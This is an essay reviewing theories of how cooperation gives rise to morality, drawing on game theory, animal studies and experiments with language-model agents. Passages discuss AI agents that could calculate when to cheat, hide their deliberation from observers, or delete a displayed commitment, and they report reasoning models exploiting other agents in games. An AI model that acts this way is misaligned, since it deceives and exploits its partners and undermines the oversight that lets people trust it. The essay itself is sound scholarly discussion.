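Two rival explanations of purity rules don't assume that the rules benefit society as a whole. Bloom, like Prinz, traces much of sexual morality to disgust. Experiments on passing disgust have had weak results, but disgust could still slowly influence what a society forbids. Smith and Kurzban think that people use purity rules to advance their own interests. For example, people who invest heavily in one relationship are more likely to oppose recreational drugs, perhaps because they associate drugs with promiscuity, which could threaten that relationship. If Smith and Kurzban are right, these rules serve some members of a society at the expense of others, as the lopsided conventions in O'Connor's models do.

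The philosopher David Wong raises the wider objection that moral traditions also describe what makes a life worthwhile. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual partly for the grace with which someone performs it. Curry's team answers that people have many goals, but only the cooperative ones are moral. This answer protects the theory by narrowing the meaning of "moral" in a way that many of the people whose morality it describes would not accept.

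### Those who can give nothing back

Many people think it is wrong to torture a stray dog or leave their great-grandchildren a ruined planet, though neither can return a favour, punish an offence or refuse to deal with someone who behaved badly. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements are of this kind. In their reply to commentators, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues accept that the discussion has clarified the theory's limits.

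The original article suggested several ways to extend the theory. People might apply a useful rule too widely, as when a shopkeeper is as polite to a tourist who will never return as to regular customers. Kindness to the helpless might also help people attract partners, because onlookers approve of it. And people may reason as if they were in Rawls's original position.

Overextended habits could explain a good deal of courtesy to strangers. They explain kindness to animals less convincingly, since people can easily tell an animal from a trading partner. Reputation explains why a person would want to be seen being kind to a dog, but not why onlookers approve. Onlookers would have reason to approve if people who are kind to dogs also tend to be kind to partners. This requires a general disposition, something like sympathy, to respond to suffering whether or not the sufferer can repay. The cooperative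 explanation then depends on the sort of drive proposed in brain-based views. Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance includes animals and future people only if someone has already decided that theirs are among the positions a reasoner might occupy.

The kind of drive Byrnes describes explains concern for animals more directly than cooperation does. Its crude detectors respond to faces and voices, and a whimpering dog has both. It also predicts that people will care more about dogs than about fish, as they generally do. Concern for future people is harder for this view to explain as well, because nobody can see or hear them. That concern may come from love of one's own descendants or from wanting the approval of people who already care about the future, and it is often too weak to change what people do.

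Cooperation explains most of the rules about property, exchange, loyalty and family that the surveys found, and it may explain some rules about self-control. It is a much weaker explanation of why people care about creatures that can neither help nor harm them. An agent that learned its morality only by dealing with others who could help and harm it would have no obvious reason to care about such creatures.

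## Whether cooperation needs sentiments or only calculation

An agent whose partners can help and harm it has reasons to treat them well even if it doesn't care about them. If it can work out when cooperation benefits it, it could cooperate only then, cheat otherwise, and have no use for guilt or sympathy. Millidge thinks moral values are a substitute for this calculation that takes less computation, so agents that can't do the calculation every time should develop something like them. Byrnes thinks a capable agent can do the calculation and doesn't need the values.

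### Values as summaries

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge argues that competition among things that copy themselves doesn't always destroy values, because humans came out of such competition. He is answering a common fear about a world with trillions of AI systems. In that scenario, systems that copy themselves quickly would compete for resources, and any that spent effort on kindness would lose to those that didn't, until only ruthless copiers remained.

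On his account, competition produces cooperation because a group that works together beats individuals who fight each other. Cooperation needs protection from cheats. Affection leads animals to help friends that will help them in turn, and anger makes them punish partners who break the terms of cooperation. Envy also helps by working against large gaps in power, which would let the strongest ignore those terms. Human societies turn these drives into ideas such as charity, duty and justice, which one generation can teach the next.

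On this view, "Thou shalt not steal" sums up a long calculation. Theft usually provokes retaliation, but not always, and a thief who could reliably pick the safe occasions would do better than an honest person. Hardly anyone can put in the effort this would take, so people follow the rule. Baumard and his co-authors used the same difficulty to explain why selection favoured a conscience. Millidge gives learning a larger role, because people take in far more information from their culture than from their innate rewards. He adds that language models learn from that culture's writings and already understand its values well.

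### The conditions

Millidge expects such values to appear only under certain conditions, and he is open about how AI systems might fail to meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might differ among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal power** | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system may be far stronger than the others |
| **Gains from trade** | Both sides profit from a deal | Systems with one fixed goal each have less to exchange |
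| **A need to deter cheating** | Many values exist to prevent it | Systems that read each other's minds may make it impossible |
| **Memory and reputation** | Past conduct affects future dealings | Memory may be much better than in humans |
| **Communication** | Agents can negotiate | Systems may send each other their internal states directly |
| **Limited computing power** | Rules save calculation | Systems may calculate the best time to cheat in every case |

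He also points out that game theory assumes separate agents, whereas AI systems might merge. An Egyptian pharaoh had to worry that a general he sent out would seize the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself instead.

Some of these departures would be less damaging than they look. A system stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others together. One commenter on the talk noted that systems with fixed goals could both gain by merging. For example, a system that wants paperclips and a much weaker one that wants staples could become a single system that gives 99% of its weight to paperclips and 1% to staples. Better memory and longer lives would make cooperation easier, partly because agents that expect to go on indefinitely have no final round in which to cheat.

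Unlike the other conditions, the need to deter cheating and the limit on computing power can each fail without ending cooperation. Cooperation can even improve, but it no longer produces values. Millidge accepts this. He says many human values would disappear among agents that could not deceive each other, and that this would perhaps be good. Agents with enough computing power might still build something recognisable as a civilisation by constantly calculating when to cheat. They might conclude that they should never cheat, but they would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

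### Habits and friendships

In the discussion of Millidge's talk, Byrnes objected that it blurs two distinctions. The first is between wanting friendship for its own sake and acting like a friend because it helps with something else. The second is between people who act like friends for gain and work out the advantage each time, and those who worked it out long ago and now do it by habit. Millidge's summaries sound like habits of this sort, which people give up easily. Byrnes used one type of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. He has walked the same way for decades without thinking about it, but he would walk differently as soon as he put on high heels. Everybody relies on thousands of such habits, and adjusting them when they stop working takes no special intelligence.

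A person who calculates every time would betray an ally as soon as cooperation stopped benefiting them, and a person who cooperates only out of habit would do the same once they noticed. Byrnes counts neither as a friend. He wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, and he doesn't think a world of well-judged alliances would contain any.

By the same reasoning, a woman who finds a wallet on an empty street and returns it must want more than a good reputation, because she would abandon a mere habit of honesty once she saw that nobody was watching.

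Byrnes argues that evolution gave people such wants, rather than leaving them to plan for the same benefits, because humans are poor planners, especially when young. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the damage will harm them later. Disliking pain for its own sake protects the body better than knowing that injuries are bad. Similarly, a man who needs allies for a raid could in theory calculate when to please his neighbours, but he may not think of it or may not bother. If he enjoys being liked, he will have allies when he needs them. He will also waste some effort on pleasing people who are no use to him, but he would lose more by missing opportunities.

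An ideal planner would not face this trade-off. It could act as if it wanted approval when that helped, and stop when it did not. Byrnes expects capable AI to be more like this planner than like the man before the raid. He says the same of curiosity, play and anger, and thinks working out when to behave in these ways is no harder than working out quantum mechanics.

Byrnes notes that people who seek approval also follow local norms, many of which exist for good reasons that nobody can state. This benefit might be harder to get by planning, because a planner that kept only the norms it understood could throw out useful ones. But it could also learn that old norms often have hidden uses, and follow them for that reason.

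Another commenter thought Millidge had the order wrong, because friendship comes first and leads to cooperation. In the theory of partner choice, people first share out of self-interest and later come to value fairness for itself, which supports Millidge's order. But that later motive is intrinsic, and Byrnes says Millidge's summaries leave intrinsic motives out.

### When thinking is costly

Byrnes and Millidge agree that the effort of planning matters. Bear and Rand (2016) model that effort in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*. Their agents sometimes meet a stranger once, in which case refusing to give always earns more, and sometimes meet a partner repeatedly, in which case giving earns more as long as the partner gives too. An agent can act on intuition, which treats all encounters alike, or deliberate to find out which kind it is in. Deliberating lowers its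 payoff by an amount that varies at random, and each agent has a limit on the reduction it will accept.

Two strategies can last. One always refuses to give and never deliberates. The other gives by intuition but, when it deliberates, refuses in one-off encounters. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) explains that the second strategy is an equilibrium when the share of repeated encounters, *r*, is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the giver loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. With the usual numbers, *c*/*b* is one third. An agent using this strategy should give up at most *c*(1 − *r*) to deliberate, which is the loss from giving multiplied by the chance that the encounter is a one-off.

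Suppose 70% of encounters in the model are repeated, so deliberating is worth up to 0.3. If the effort it takes varies uniformly between 0 and 1, agents deliberate 30% of the time and give in the other 70% of one-off meetings. If the effort never exceeds 0.3, they always deliberate and never give to a stranger they will not meet again. Byrnes would also expect easier deliberation to end kindness to strangers.

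*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017), a reply to this model, shows that the outcome depends on how the effort needed to deliberate is distributed. Under other distributions, selection can favour agents that refuse by intuition but give after deliberating if there will be consequences. Deliberation then increases cooperation, but only where cooperation serves the agent's own interest.

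Even when deliberation takes little effort, it can leave an agent worse off if it is inaccurate. Suppose that 90% of encounters are repeated, and that deliberation mistakes repeated encounters for one-off ones, or the reverse, 10% of the time. An agent that deliberates correctly refuses to give in 9% of encounters, saving 1 unit each time, for an average gain of 0.09 units per encounter. In another 9% it wrongly refuses a lasting partner and loses the 2 units that mutual giving would have brought, for an average loss of 0.18. The agent would do better to give without deliberating, even if deliberation took no effort. Bear and colleagues also found that when repeated encounters are common enough, selection favours agents who intuitively give to everyone, whatever clues they have about the situation.

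This gives Millidge's view some support. An agent with great computing power still may not know whether a stranger will come back or whether anyone is watching, so a very clever agent with poor information might do best with a simple rule. But Byrnes's point about habits still holds, because an agent that follows the rule because its information is poor will abandon it once that information improves.

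Whether people behave like these agents is less clear. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) cites a pooled analysis in which people who relied on intuition were more generous in one-off games than people who deliberated. A replication across several laboratories then cast doubt on the effect of time pressure, but 66% of participants in its hurried condition had answered too late. A later study that avoided this problem found more cooperation under time pressure.

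Bear and Rand's agents can't see one another's motives or whether a partner stopped to think, so deliberation takes time and effort but never harms their reputation.

### When others can see the thinking

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain why with the envelope game. Suppose Nina and Omar are business partners. In each round Nina receives a sealed envelope with the size of her temptation to cheat written inside. She can open it or leave it closed, and then she cooperates or cheats. Omar sees both choices and decides whether to stay in the partnership.

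Suppose Nina gains 2 and Omar gains 3 from each round of cooperation. If Nina cheats, she usually gains 3, but one time in ten she gains 50, and Omar always loses 30. If Omar stays, there is a 90% chance of another round, so lasting cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to Nina.

If Omar leaves only when Nina cheats, she loses nothing by looking in the envelope. She will pass up the small temptations but take the 50, since the partnership is worth only 20 to her. Omar can then expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3 per round, so he would be better off without her. If he instead leaves whenever she looks, opening the envelope ends the partnership, and she might as well take whatever is inside. That is worth 7.7 on average, less than the 20 she gets by not looking, so she keeps the envelope closed.

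In general, if *a* is Nina's gain from a round of cooperation, *w* the chance of another round, and *p* the chance of a low temptation, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × low temptation + (1 − *p*) × high temptation

Cooperation with looking requires the partnership to be worth at least as much as the *high* temptation. Not looking therefore matters when temptations are occasionally huge but modest on average. If the largest temptation were 15, Omar would not care whether Nina looked, because she would never take it. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learn or evolve, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. Some populations ended with constant cheating, and others settled on cooperation without looking, even though none of the players had reasoned their way to it.

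In people, an emotion could keep the envelope closed. Someone in love doesn't compare their partner with every new acquaintance, and someone with a strong sense of honesty may feel that even considering theft is wrong. The paper similarly describes anger as punishing without looking at what the punisher will lose.

The envelope game is the best reply to Byrnes's claim that an ideal planner loses nothing by acting as if it cared. Nina can calculate without effort or error, but she does better if she doesn't calculate. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for players who meet only once.

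The reply depends on the assumption that Nina can't look in secret. This is weaker than what Frank needed, since Omar only has to notice that she is weighing the temptation, not detect a motive that will bind her later. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people do show when they are deliberating, because it slows their answers, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. In one experiment they cite, readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of people who hesitated first.

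However, people can also calculate that cooperating without checking the cost will make them look good. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that people who cooperated without checking the cost were more trustworthy, and that people checked less when others could see whether they checked.

An AI system could weigh a temptation in a fraction of a second, without blushing or stammering. If its partners see only its answers, they cannot tell whether it looked, so the assumption fails and Byrnes's planner can look in every envelope undetected. If they can inspect its reasoning, they can tell when it has looked more reliably than Omar could with Nina.

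### Choosing to be bound

A calculating agent might foresee all this and decide to stop calculating. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier bases a theory of morality on such a decision. He describes a "straightforward maximiser", which always does whatever benefits it most at the time, and a "constrained maximiser", which keeps fair agreements with anyone it expects to keep them too, even when breaking them would benefit it more. Gauthier argues that a rational agent would choose to be the constrained kind, because others would then offer it deals that nobody would offer a known opportunist.

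How well this works depends on how accurately agents can read each other. In the donation game, let *m* be the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate, and let *e* be the chance that an opportunist fools a constrained agent and exploits it. If *s* is the share of constrained agents, they average 2*sm* − (1 − *s*)*e*, while opportunists average 3*se*. If half the agents are constrained, they do better than opportunists when *m* is more than twice *e*. If only a tenth are constrained, *m* must be more than six times *e*, so the disposition is hard to establish but easier to maintain. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. He also assumed that thinking takes no time or effort.

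Derek Parfit objected that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it leads to are irrational. It may be useful to be known as someone who always carries out threats, but that does not make it rational to carry out a disastrous one. Gauthier's agent faces this problem when its partner has done its share and the agent has nothing left to gain by keeping the bargain. If the agent can reconsider at that point, the partner should not have trusted it, so the disposition has to be difficult to undo.

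People can't switch off guilt when it becomes inconvenient, but software may not be constrained in this way. An agent that can edit itself, or whose owner can edit it, could show its partners a sincere disposition and delete it later. A commitment would then require some way to lock the code, or partners who keep checking it.

The philosopher Peter Danielson tested dispositions like Gauthier's by writing them as computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). The programs were completely transparent, since each could read the others' code. Even so, two conditional cooperators can get stuck in an endless loop, because each has to simulate the other to predict whether it will cooperate. A program can avoid the loop by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then it doesn't cooperate with other programs that would have cooperated in return.

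Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a more general solution in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. A theorem in logic guarantees that two such programs will find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs in detail. Agents that feel nothing can therefore cooperate dependably if they can read each other's code perfectly and have enough computing power.

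Danielson's most successful player was less noble than Gauthier's constrained maximiser, because it cooperated only when it had to in order to get cooperation back. In our donation game, it earned 2 against a conditional cooperator, as a constrained maximiser would. Against a player who gave unconditionally, it refused to give and earned 3. The 2014 paper's improved program also exploits unconditional givers. Most people would think it shabby to exploit somebody for being too kind to retaliate. One commenter on Millidge's talk worried that flexible selfish agents could exploit humans in the same way, because humans often cooperate on principle when it doesn't benefit them.

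### Caring about agents like oneself

Agents usually have neither each other's code nor a view of each other's deliberations, and must judge by behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, a paper from 2025, designed an agent for this situation, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about another agent to the extent that it believes the other is the same type as itself:

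utility = own payoff + (belief that the other is the same type) × the other's payoff

In the donation game, it gives when 3 times this belief is greater than 1, which means it must think the chance is better than one in three. This is the *c*/*b* threshold again, applied to a belief about character.

The agent starts with a belief of 50% and revises it as it watches what others do. Suppose it assigns a 25% chance to the partner being selfish and 25% to the partner being an unconditional altruist, and one action in 40 is accidentally reversed. If the partner gives, the belief rises to about 66%. If the partner refuses, it falls to about 5%, and the agent stops giving.

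The agent also considers what its partner must think of it. If the agent accidentally refused first, a partner of its own type would have good reason to refuse in return. When the partner then refuses, the agent's belief that they are the same type rises to 66%. A rule that copies the partner's last move doesn't distinguish justified retaliation from selfishness.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested these agents against selfish and altruistic ones in simulated evolution. Every interaction was different, with varying numbers of players, options and payoffs. When 2.5% of actions went wrong, selfish agents did best if pairs met only once or twice, but reciprocators became the most common type if pairs met three times or more. When pairs met nine times, reciprocators did better than selfish agents until errors reached about 30%. Reciprocators also spread among agents that never met twice, if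 enough others saw what they did. In that case, mistaken observations harmed reciprocators more than mistaken actions did, and selfish agents took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong.

Concern for others has a practical advantage because games vary. The rule "copy your partner's last move" has no clear meaning when yesterday's choice was whether to lend a tool and today's is between three ways of sharing food. An agent that values its partner's payoff knows what to do in both cases.

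But the selfish agents in this study are short-sighted. They choose whatever gives them the highest payoff in the current interaction, and never give in order to earn trust that they can exploit later. Byrnes's planner would do exactly that, and its behaviour could be identical to a reciprocator's until the last profitable round. The simulations therefore show that conditional concern can beat simple selfishness using only evidence from behaviour, but not that it can beat selfishness that plans ahead. The payoffs also include no penalty for thinking, although tracking what everyone believes about everyone else would quickly become unmanageable without the study's simplifying assumption that agents know when they have seen the same events.

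The reciprocator also values the welfare only of agents it takes to be like itself, a concern that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call parochial. Once it recognizes that an agent is of another type, it may give that agent nothing, even if the agent is harmless or generous.

### Watching acts and watching motives

Millidge expects perfect monitoring to make moral values unnecessary, while the envelope game suggests that being watched makes them advantageous. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of monitoring. If partners can detect and respond to every act of cheating, even a purely selfish agent will cooperate, so its motives don't matter. If partners can tell what an agent is like but can't see everything it does, good motives become valuable. The owner of the distant shop in Frank's example is in this position, since she can judge the manager's character but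 can't watch the till.

Byrnes therefore seems right about an agent that predicts consequences accurately and keeps its reasoning hidden. It has no need to care about anyone, and nothing in these models would make it start. An agent whose partners can see its reasoning has a selfish reason to become trustworthy, however little effort thinking takes. But a proof, a locked program or a feeling could make it trustworthy, and its partners need not care which. Humans had only feelings available, so human cooperation is poor evidence that other agents would develop feelings too.

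Millidge mostly agreed when a critic argued that no natural force reliably produces goodness, and that competition certainly does not. He now says only that competition can produce goodness in some circumstances, as it did in human evolution. He still thinks many kinds of agent may end up cooperating, but he accepts that they may exclude humans and that their cooperation need not resemble what people regard as good.

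Other readers of the talk asked who would be included. One compared a society of AI systems to an economy of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. This reader argued that corporations are useful because people benefit from them, but that a world of only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that competition had produced goodness mainly between humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is not an encouraging precedent.

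## What cooperation has produced in animals and artificial agents

Humans are a poor test of whether cooperation can create morality, because they have both human brains and a long history of cooperating. Other agents cooperate without human brains. Some fish trade services on reefs, apes share food and help one another, and thousands of computer programs now play versions of the donation game.

What these cases prove depends on whether one is looking for cooperative behaviour, norms or concern for others. Cooperative behaviour means giving something up to benefit someone else, and selfish agents are capable of it. A norm requires more, because members of the group must enforce a rule on each other, even in dealings that don't affect them. Concern for others means helping them for their own sake, when one is unlikely to get anything in return.

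### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off larger fish, shows how much cooperation is possible with a very small brain. It prefers its clients' mucus to their parasites, so it has a reason to cheat at every meal by eating mucus instead. When a cleaner cheats, clients with no other cleaner nearby chase it instead of leaving. Cleaners rarely cheat predators, which could eat them.

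Cleaner fish also respond to an audience. Bshary and Grutter reported in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006) that client fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen treating another fish well. Cleaners learned to eat less-preferred food when their choice affected their access to further meals.

Male cleaner fish also punish their partners. Cleaners sometimes work in pairs, and when the female bites a client, the client leaves and the male loses his meal too. He then chases her, and she bites clients less afterwards. The male is protecting his own food, even though the chase looks like enforcing a rule, and there is no sign that either fish cares about the client.

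Cleaner fish are therefore good evidence that partner choice can produce honest dealing, but not that it produces a conscience. Baumard and his co-authors argue that a conscience becomes useful when partners judge motives as well as acts, and a client fish probably notices only whether it gets bitten.

### Apes and unequal shares

People often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for apes in *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game* (2007). One chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two trays of raisins. One tray might hold eight for the proposer and two for its partner, and the other five for each. The partner could then help pull the chosen tray within reach or refuse. Proposers usually chose the tray that was better for themselves, and partners accepted almost any offer above zero.

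A later experiment by Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (2013), found more generous offers. Proposers chose between a token for an equal split and one for an unequal split, and they chose the equal split more often when the partner had to agree. But no partner ever refused an unequal split, so it is unclear why the proposers would have feared a refusal.

The best-known evidence that animals resent unfairness is a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for food. A monkey that got cucumber while its neighbour got a grape sometimes threw the cucumber back or stopped trading. The review *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* cites this and later experiments as evidence that various social species show inequity aversion, a dislike of getting less than a companion.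 However, a monkey that refuses cucumber makes the division more unequal, because its neighbour keeps the grape, whereas a refusal in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing.

A monkey that refuses cucumber when its partner gets a grape might just be disappointed, because it can see the grape and doesn't get it. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* by pooling the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Treating a partner better raised the odds of refusal by about 29%, but the estimate was compatible with no effect. Seeing a better food raised the odds by about 67%, a reliable difference. In trials where the animal saw the better food, it made no difference whether a partner received it.

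These results greatly weaken the case for a sense of fairness in animals, but they don't settle the question. The analysis covered only tasks in which an animal accepts or rejects a reward, so it left out nearly all the research on dogs and all experiments in which animals had to work together. For capuchins alone, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real effect. By contrast, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else, and researchers have found this behavior in children in every culture they have studied.

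The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes this difference to how early humans lived. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he argues that apes feel sympathy for relatives and friends, but that only humans came to depend on foraging together. They had to choose good partners, and they began to see a partner as an equal who deserved a share. *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011), a paper from his group, supports this argument. In its experiment, three-year-olds shared a reward more equally when they had worked together for it, but working together made no such difference for chimpanzees.

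De Waal emphasised what humans and apes have in common. His *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) describes chimpanzees that embrace the loser of a fight, make up after quarrels and break up others' fights. He regarded these behaviours as the building blocks of morality, but thought impartial judgement about right and wrong was probably unique to humans. So he and Tomasello mostly agreed about sympathy, and differed more over fairness and group rules.

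A chimpanzee that comforts the loser of a fight is showing something close to concern, and one that breaks up other animals' fights may be doing something close to enforcing a norm. But a chimpanzee's brain resembles a human's more than almost any other animal's does. The cleaner wrasse, whose brain is much less like a human's, shows neither. We would expect this if concern depends on drives that mammals share, as Byrnes proposes, but apes and fish also live differently, so the comparison can't rule out other explanations.

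### Agents that have read about morality

Software can be much less similar to humans than fish are, and experimenters can control its whole history. Most recent experiments, however, use language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a model trained on human text to take actions, often alongside other such systems. Before its first game, the model has already learned from many stories about friends and cheats, and from the scientific literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Companies then train it to be helpful and honest.

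When language models cooperate, they may be repeating what humans learned from their own dealings. This is a serious confound, because the models' cooperation then doesn't show that interaction between agents produces it. To limit the problem, Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did not tell their models that a game would be repeated, partly because the models might have learned from the literature that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games. Withholding that information does not remove the influence of everything else the models learned about people in training.

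These experiments can still show which arrangements keep cooperation going among agents that already understand it, but not that the agents got their morality from interacting.

### Moral types in a simulated tribe

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues simulated a band of hunter-gatherers using language-model agents. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. The agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Hunting was dangerous, and more likely to succeed in a group.

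Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four moral types. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who helped others, kin-focused agents helped their family, and selfish agents helped nobody. Before acting, each agent checked that its plan fit its type, and children inherited their parents' type unchanged. The simulation determined only which types survived. Each run began with two agents of each type, and the table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

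| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of food, types visible** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Little time to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. When food was scarce, selfish agents occasionally killed each other because they reasoned that another selfish agent was a dangerous rival.

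Zhou and colleagues suggest that universal kindness does best when others' characters are hard to judge, because universal helpers don't need to judge anyone and nobody mistakes them for cheats. The runs with hidden types fit this explanation. The runs with little time to talk fit it less well, since reciprocal agents survived in more of them than universal helpers did. With only four runs in each setting, both patterns could be chance.

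The simulation offers some support for the claim that cooperative characters can outlast selfish ones where hunting together helps. It doesn't answer the question in the paper's title, because its agents could not become moral or stop being moral. For example, a universal helper that kept losing food to free-riders was instructed to go on helping.

### Which strategies spread

Other experiments let agents write their own strategies. In an early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) told groups of 12 agents to end up with as many units as possible. In each round, one agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Partners never met again, but a giver could see how the other agent had treated its last partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and passed their strategies on to new agents.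 This process ran for ten generations.

Cooperation grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to grow in two of the five runs. In those two runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. This looks like equilibrium selection, where small differences at the start determine which pattern takes hold, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

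Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One from the tenth generation gave less to anyone who had recently given less than 24%. A group that treats stingy members worse, even when they were stingy to someone else, has something like a norm. But agents that were trying to get rich and had read about reputation could have devised this rule without caring about anyone it helped or harmed.

Results from newer models are mixed. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from three companies to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts set these attitudes, as they set the moral types in the simulated tribe. In populations of 12, successful attitudes then replaced unsuccessful ones until only one was left. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and nobody made mistakes, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the twelve combinations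 of model and prompt, and the neutral one narrowly led in the other two.

Cooperation did much worse when aggressive agents started as two thirds of the population. With 10% of moves going wrong, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. They would have taken over in about 67% of runs by chance alone, so selection did little to help cooperators. OpenAI's model had been the least cooperative in 2024, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of these four models.

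Cooperation is even harder to sustain in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies, and simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. Selfish strategies came to dominate in larger groups, and everyone ended up with little. In one of the games, players had less reason to contribute as the group grew. They could put a unit into a common pot, which doubled it and divided the result equally, so a contributor got back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had contributed, so they couldn't single out a free-rider.

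### Deals between selfish agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. In one-off games, all the newer models almost always exploited the other players, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added four arrangements. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see each partner's record. The other two arrangements used mediators and contracts. In the donation game, for example, a mediator might give on behalf of both players if both hand over their decisions, but refuse on behalf of a player who hands over alone. A player who hands over then never gives to a partner who refuses, and earns 2 if the partner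 also hands over. A contract might require anyone who refuses to pay 2 to a partner who gives. If the partner gives, a player then earns 2 by giving and 1 by refusing. If the partner refuses, the player earns 1 by giving and 0 by refusing.

On a scale where 0% means that everyone refuses to cooperate and 100% that everyone cooperates, average payoffs were as follows:

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After copying of successful models |
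|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners shown** | 23% | – |
| **Reputation, with only the partner's record** | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, though each also allows an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. The weak effect of reputation is therefore surprising. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They rarely gave fairness as a reason for their choices. The most common reasons were their own payoff and what would be stable.

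This result clearly shows that cooperative behaviour doesn't require moral sentiments. It also helps explain the right-hand column, because competition favoured models that correctly identified when cooperating was in their interest. But it depends on somebody enforcing the contract or running the mediator honestly, and Binmore's objection to Harsanyi was that early humans had no such outside authority.

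### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Byrnes expects a capable planner to cooperate only when cooperating benefits it. Early evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seemed to support him. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a one-off game with a common pot, it contributed in 96% of trials, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 trials out of 100 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 trials without reasoning and 3 with it.

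Groups of reasoning models also did badly together. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 players earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players. In mixed groups, o1 exploited the GPT-4o players and earned more than they did.

Even in this study, reasoning did not fully explain whether models cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 trials without extended thinking and in 96 with it, while DeepSeek's V3, also without explicit reasoning, cooperated in only 3.

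Results from newer models make the simple explanation harder to defend. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Turning on reasoning made little difference in the two models that allowed a direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without reasoning differed by half a percentage point.

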